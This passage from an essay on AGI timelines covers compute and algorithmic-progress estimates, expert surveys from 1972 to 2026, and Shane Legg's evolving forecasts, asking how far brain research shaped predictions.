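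Bigger runs are possible with existing equipment. The largest data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of their peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, these would perform

1.5 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

in a hundred days, ten times as much as Grok 4 took.

But training runs are outgrowing the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about 6 times in 2023, and total capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year Epoch AI measured. If the largest run grows 5 times a year, its share of total capacity nearly doubles annually, which cannot continue for long. If growth in training compute slowed to 2.6 times a year while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the remaining six orders of magnitude would take 6.7 years from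 2025 instead of 5.1, moving the example date from 2030 to about 2032. Capacity for running AI agents grew faster, at 4.6 times in a year, but that helps developers use finished models, including in their own research, more than it helps them train larger ones.

Algorithmic progress remains much harder to measure than progress in chips. The three estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* are all about three- or fourfold a year, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Much of what is called algorithmic progress may come from better training data.

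Some algorithmic progress may also come from increases in computing power. In one set of experiments, a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. An improvement like this grows as developers build larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. Forecasters who multiply compute by algorithmic progress treat the two as independent. If the two are linked, a shortage of chips would slow both, and the delay to 2032 would be too short.

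The best guess of 10 times a year also tests the anchors. Combined with compute growing 5 times a year, it makes effective compute grow 50 times a year, enough to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in seven years, by 2027. If no transformative model appears by about then, either the requirement is higher than 10^35 or the yearly gain is tenfold on today's tasks but smaller on tasks AI cannot yet do.

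## What experts forecast and the reasons they gave

Cotra published the model behind her date, so readers can see which numbers affected it. Most experts just give a year, and someone has to ask them whether brain research influenced it. Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, came close to asking this in 1972, when he polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would reach adult human intelligence and what brain studies would contribute. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reprint only the answers about timing: 1 for ten years, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. They label these figures as percentages, but the figures add up to only 62, so they are probably head counts. If so, about seven in ten expected to wait at least fifty years.

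Müller and Bostrom also publish votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked 50 years of AI research. Participants voted on when they expected three things to happen.

| Event | Within 50 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| People understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | 49% | 29% | 21% |
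| People understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 46% | 40% | 14% |

Nearly half the voters expected scientists to understand the brain well enough to simulate thought within fifty years, but fewer than a fifth expected machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence by then. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the number of voters ranged from 89 to 123 and simulating thought is easier than simulating all of intelligence. Still, many voters seem to have believed that a lot of work would remain even after scientists understood the brain.

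### The routes experts expected to work

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a specialist conference in Washington. The median participant gave a 50 percent chance that AI would pass a Turing test by 2040. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the approaches participants could choose from included neural networks, probability theory, evolutionary learning, hand-coded knowledge and a design that combined several methods, but not neuroscience or cognitive science. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that a majority preferred to combine methods and that probability theory was the most popular single approach.

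Participants thought that an extra $100 billion a year would bring AGI forward by only a few years. (Some forms said $1 billion by mistake.) Like McCarthy, many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people. That was a forecast about K, the knowledge a designer needs, and it underestimated what companies would later achieve by spending heavily on computing. People who attend an AGI conference are also likely to be optimistic about AGI, so the 2040 date doesn't represent the field.

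Müller and Bostrom ran a larger survey between November 2012 and May 2013. They got 170 responses from 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living AI authors. They asked when a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2040 for a 50 percent chance and 2075 for a 90 percent chance.

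Before giving dates, respondents ticked the research approaches they thought might contribute most to such a machine. They could choose as many of the 17 options as they liked.

| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42% |
| Methods discovered by neuroscientists | 42% |
| Neural networks | 40% |
| Faster computers | 37% |
| Large datasets | 36% |
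| Methods nobody knows yet | 33% |
| Emulating a whole brain | 29% |
| Nothing will ever work | 18% |

Approaches based on the study of minds and brains took the top three places. One was cognitive architectures, programs that combine memory, perception, reasoning and other abilities in one design. Specialists voting for their own subjects don't explain this ranking, since only 17 respondents came from psychology, cognitive science or biology and 107 were computer scientists. Neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, which together later produced language models, came just behind. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest only weeks before the first questionnaires went out.

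Müller and Bostrom found no correlation worth reporting between the approaches people ticked and the years they gave, so there is no sign that enthusiasm for neuroscience made people expect AGI sooner. Brain research could still have influenced their forecasts. One person might tick neuroscience because it is advancing quickly and give an early year, while another might tick it because they think AGI has to wait for it and it is slow, and give a late one. Those answers would cancel out when the survey looked for a correlation.

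The groups disagreed about brain emulation: 46 percent of the AGI group ticked it, but none of the most-cited authors did. The AGI group, who were people at two Oxford conferences at least partly organised or hosted by Müller and Bostrom, supplied 72 of the 170 responses and about two thirds of all the ticks for emulation.

Response rates ranged from 65 percent in that group to 10 percent in the Greek one. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether other sceptics had stayed away. Three then answered. Two of them belonged to the group of most-cited authors and expected AGI earlier than that group's median, but three answers are too few to show whether sceptics had stayed away.

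### Surveys of machine-learning researchers

Later surveys drew on people who had published at machine-learning conferences, and they mostly dropped the question about routes. AI Impacts ran two of the three surveys below and lists the results of all three. *Forecasting AI Progress* describes the other one, from 2019. AI Impacts asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 2019 survey asked its new respondents about a somewhat lower standard, machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Both standards are higher than Müller and Bostrom's.

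| Survey | Answers | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2039 | 2059 | 2119 |
| 2022 | 461 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The 2023 survey shows how much a forecast date can depend on wording. AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would outperform people at all tasks, and others when machines would do so at all occupations. *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Treating the two as phrasings of one question gives a combined median of 2073. Researchers who think about a whole job may picture obstacles that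 a list of tasks does not bring to mind, but nobody has shown that this explains the 69-year gap.

The wording of the tasks question hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so the 13-year change in its answers is better evidence that opinion really changed. The 2022 survey took place a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey came after GPT-4. No discovery about the brain attracted nearly as much attention in those months. The sample also changed, from two conferences to six publication venues, so the results don't show how much any one respondent's forecast changed.

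*Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey of people who had answered a similar survey in 2016. Between the two surveys, AI had mastered Go without human examples and started to write fluent paragraphs, but the group's date for a 50 percent chance moved later, from 2062 to 2076. Evidently, new AI results don't always shorten forecasts, even among people who follow them professionally.

AI Impacts also asked some respondents how much slower past progress would have been with less of each of five inputs: researchers' effort, cheaper computing, training data, funding and better algorithms. Brain research could count only as a source of algorithms. The large surveys can't show that neuroscience had no influence, because respondents had so little chance to mention it.

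### One forecaster over 25 years

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has explained his forecast repeatedly since the 2000s. He told TIME in 2023 that he formed it more than two decades earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He started his doctorate in AI in 2003 and later gained first-hand knowledge of neuroscience at University College London, where he worked under Peter Dayan, one of the three scientists who matched dopamine to errors in predicting reward.

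Legg (2009) wrote in a December blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back for much longer and that the main question was whether people could find the right algorithms. He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020, and it did so two years late. One of the big influences on him that year was learning how much people understood about the brain. At a high level, the brain looked to him like a sensible design for an AGI, with temporal-difference learning at its core. Each such finding was a hint that narrowed the range of designs an engineer had to search.

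Legg was much less hopeful about the cortex. He thought wiring diagrams would not explain much by themselves, and he suspected that neuroscientists who studied the cortex would be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years. When a reader said that the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum disagreed strongly with his dates, Legg answered that cognitive science seemed shaky to him and "almost like philosophy". Three years later, respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey ranked cognitive science first among the research approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence.

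Legg had been predicting for ten years that AGI would arrive in 2025, and this neuroscience didn't change that date. In 2009 he still thought 2025 was the most likely year. He gave 2028 as the average, but attributed the later average to working out his probabilities more carefully. What he had learned about the brain may have made him more confident, but he didn't say so.

In December 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. A distribution of this kind has a long tail on the late side, and two numbers, μ and σ, fix its shape. Counting in years from the end of 2011,

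mode: e^(μ − σ²) = 13

mean: e^(μ + σ²/2) = 16

which gives σ ≈ 0.37 and a median of e^μ ≈ 14.9 years, or late 2026. With F for the chance that AGI has arrived by a given date, the curve also implies what Legg should have thought later on if AGI had not arrived and he had learned nothing else:

chance by 2028 = (F(2028) − F(now)) / (1 − F(now))

For late November 2026, this is (0.574 − 0.498) / (1 − 0.498), or about 15 percent. For Legg's "by 2028", the table gives a range from the start to the end of that year.

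| Date | Legg's forecast | What the 2011 curve implies |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 42% to 51% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | 26% to 36% |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028 (provisional) | 15% |

The year in Legg's forecast has barely changed since 2011, and keeping the same year as it approaches takes growing confidence. In 2023, his 50 percent was about what the old curve implied. By November 2026, his probability was more than four times what the curve implied. His last two forecasts are for "minimal AGI", an agent that matches ordinary people across the usual range of mental tasks. He defined AGI in nearly the same way in 2023, so an easier definition doesn't explain the rise since then.

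The reasons Legg gave in 2023 were mostly about computing and data. When Patel asked him in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* how he had made such a reasonable forecast so early, Legg said Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. Anyone who found algorithms that could use them would benefit, and in the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime. Legg was recalling his reasoning years later, and the 2009 post mentions the growth of computing but not of data.

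In the 2023 interview, Legg used the brain to identify what language models lacked. He compared the text a model is reading to working memory, and its trained connections to the synapses of the cortex. People also have a hippocampus, which quickly stores particular events. Legg thought models would need a design change to do the same, but he saw no big obstacles to this.

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg reasoned almost entirely from the faults of existing systems. They were poor at learning new skills over a long period, and at visual problems such as judging which of two cars is bigger when one is further away. He expected minimal AGI in about two years because he saw ways to fix these faults and the systems' measured performance was improving. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal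 AGI"* adds that he expected full AGI, which would also match people's most exceptional achievements, three to six years after that. He compared the brain's 20 watts with a data centre's 200 megawatts, and its slow nerve signals with the speed of light, but only to argue that machines would eventually go far beyond people.

Legg drew on neuroscience to decide what to build, as did Hassabis, whose 2010 plan came out of the same university. Legg's estimate of when AGI will arrive depends much less on neuroscience.

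### What changed other people's minds

Until 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both thought Legg's forecast was crazy. That year, according to TIME, they began to predict human-level AI within five to twenty years. Bengio cited ChatGPT, while Hinton compared large language models with the brain. He told *MIT Technology Review* that a brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person has. From this difference he concluded that the machine's way of learning might be better than the brain's. Neuroscientists had known the rough number of synapses for decades, so the new evidence was GPT-4.

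The pseudonymous essayist Gwern treats GPT-3 (2020) as the decisive public sign that Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg were right about the importance of computing power. More recent forecasters who explain their reasoning rely on the same kind of evidence. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* moved its dates slightly earlier and added two measurements to METR's: how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and how much revenue it brings in. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews his earlier case for AGI by 2030, which relied on four trends: larger training runs, training by reward, longer reasoning and better software for running models as agents. All four had continued, but his specific predictions for the end of 2026 had still been too slow. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events,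 and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had done better, and company leaders had been only a little too optimistic.

These people chose to publish their reasons, so they may not be typical. A panel that follows the same experts over time and asks them to explain each answer is better evidence. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.7 million words of such explanations for views on fast and slow progress. The median expert on their panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. Most of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

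The panel was still cautious about AGI in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100. The median expert said 2050, the date Cotra had given six years before, and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute also asked which factors would enable or block AGI, a question that is the nearest recent equivalent to Müller and Bostrom's about routes. A panel can record only the reasons people are aware of and willing to give. For example, an expert may credit a benchmark for a change of mind that was influenced more by what colleagues were saying.
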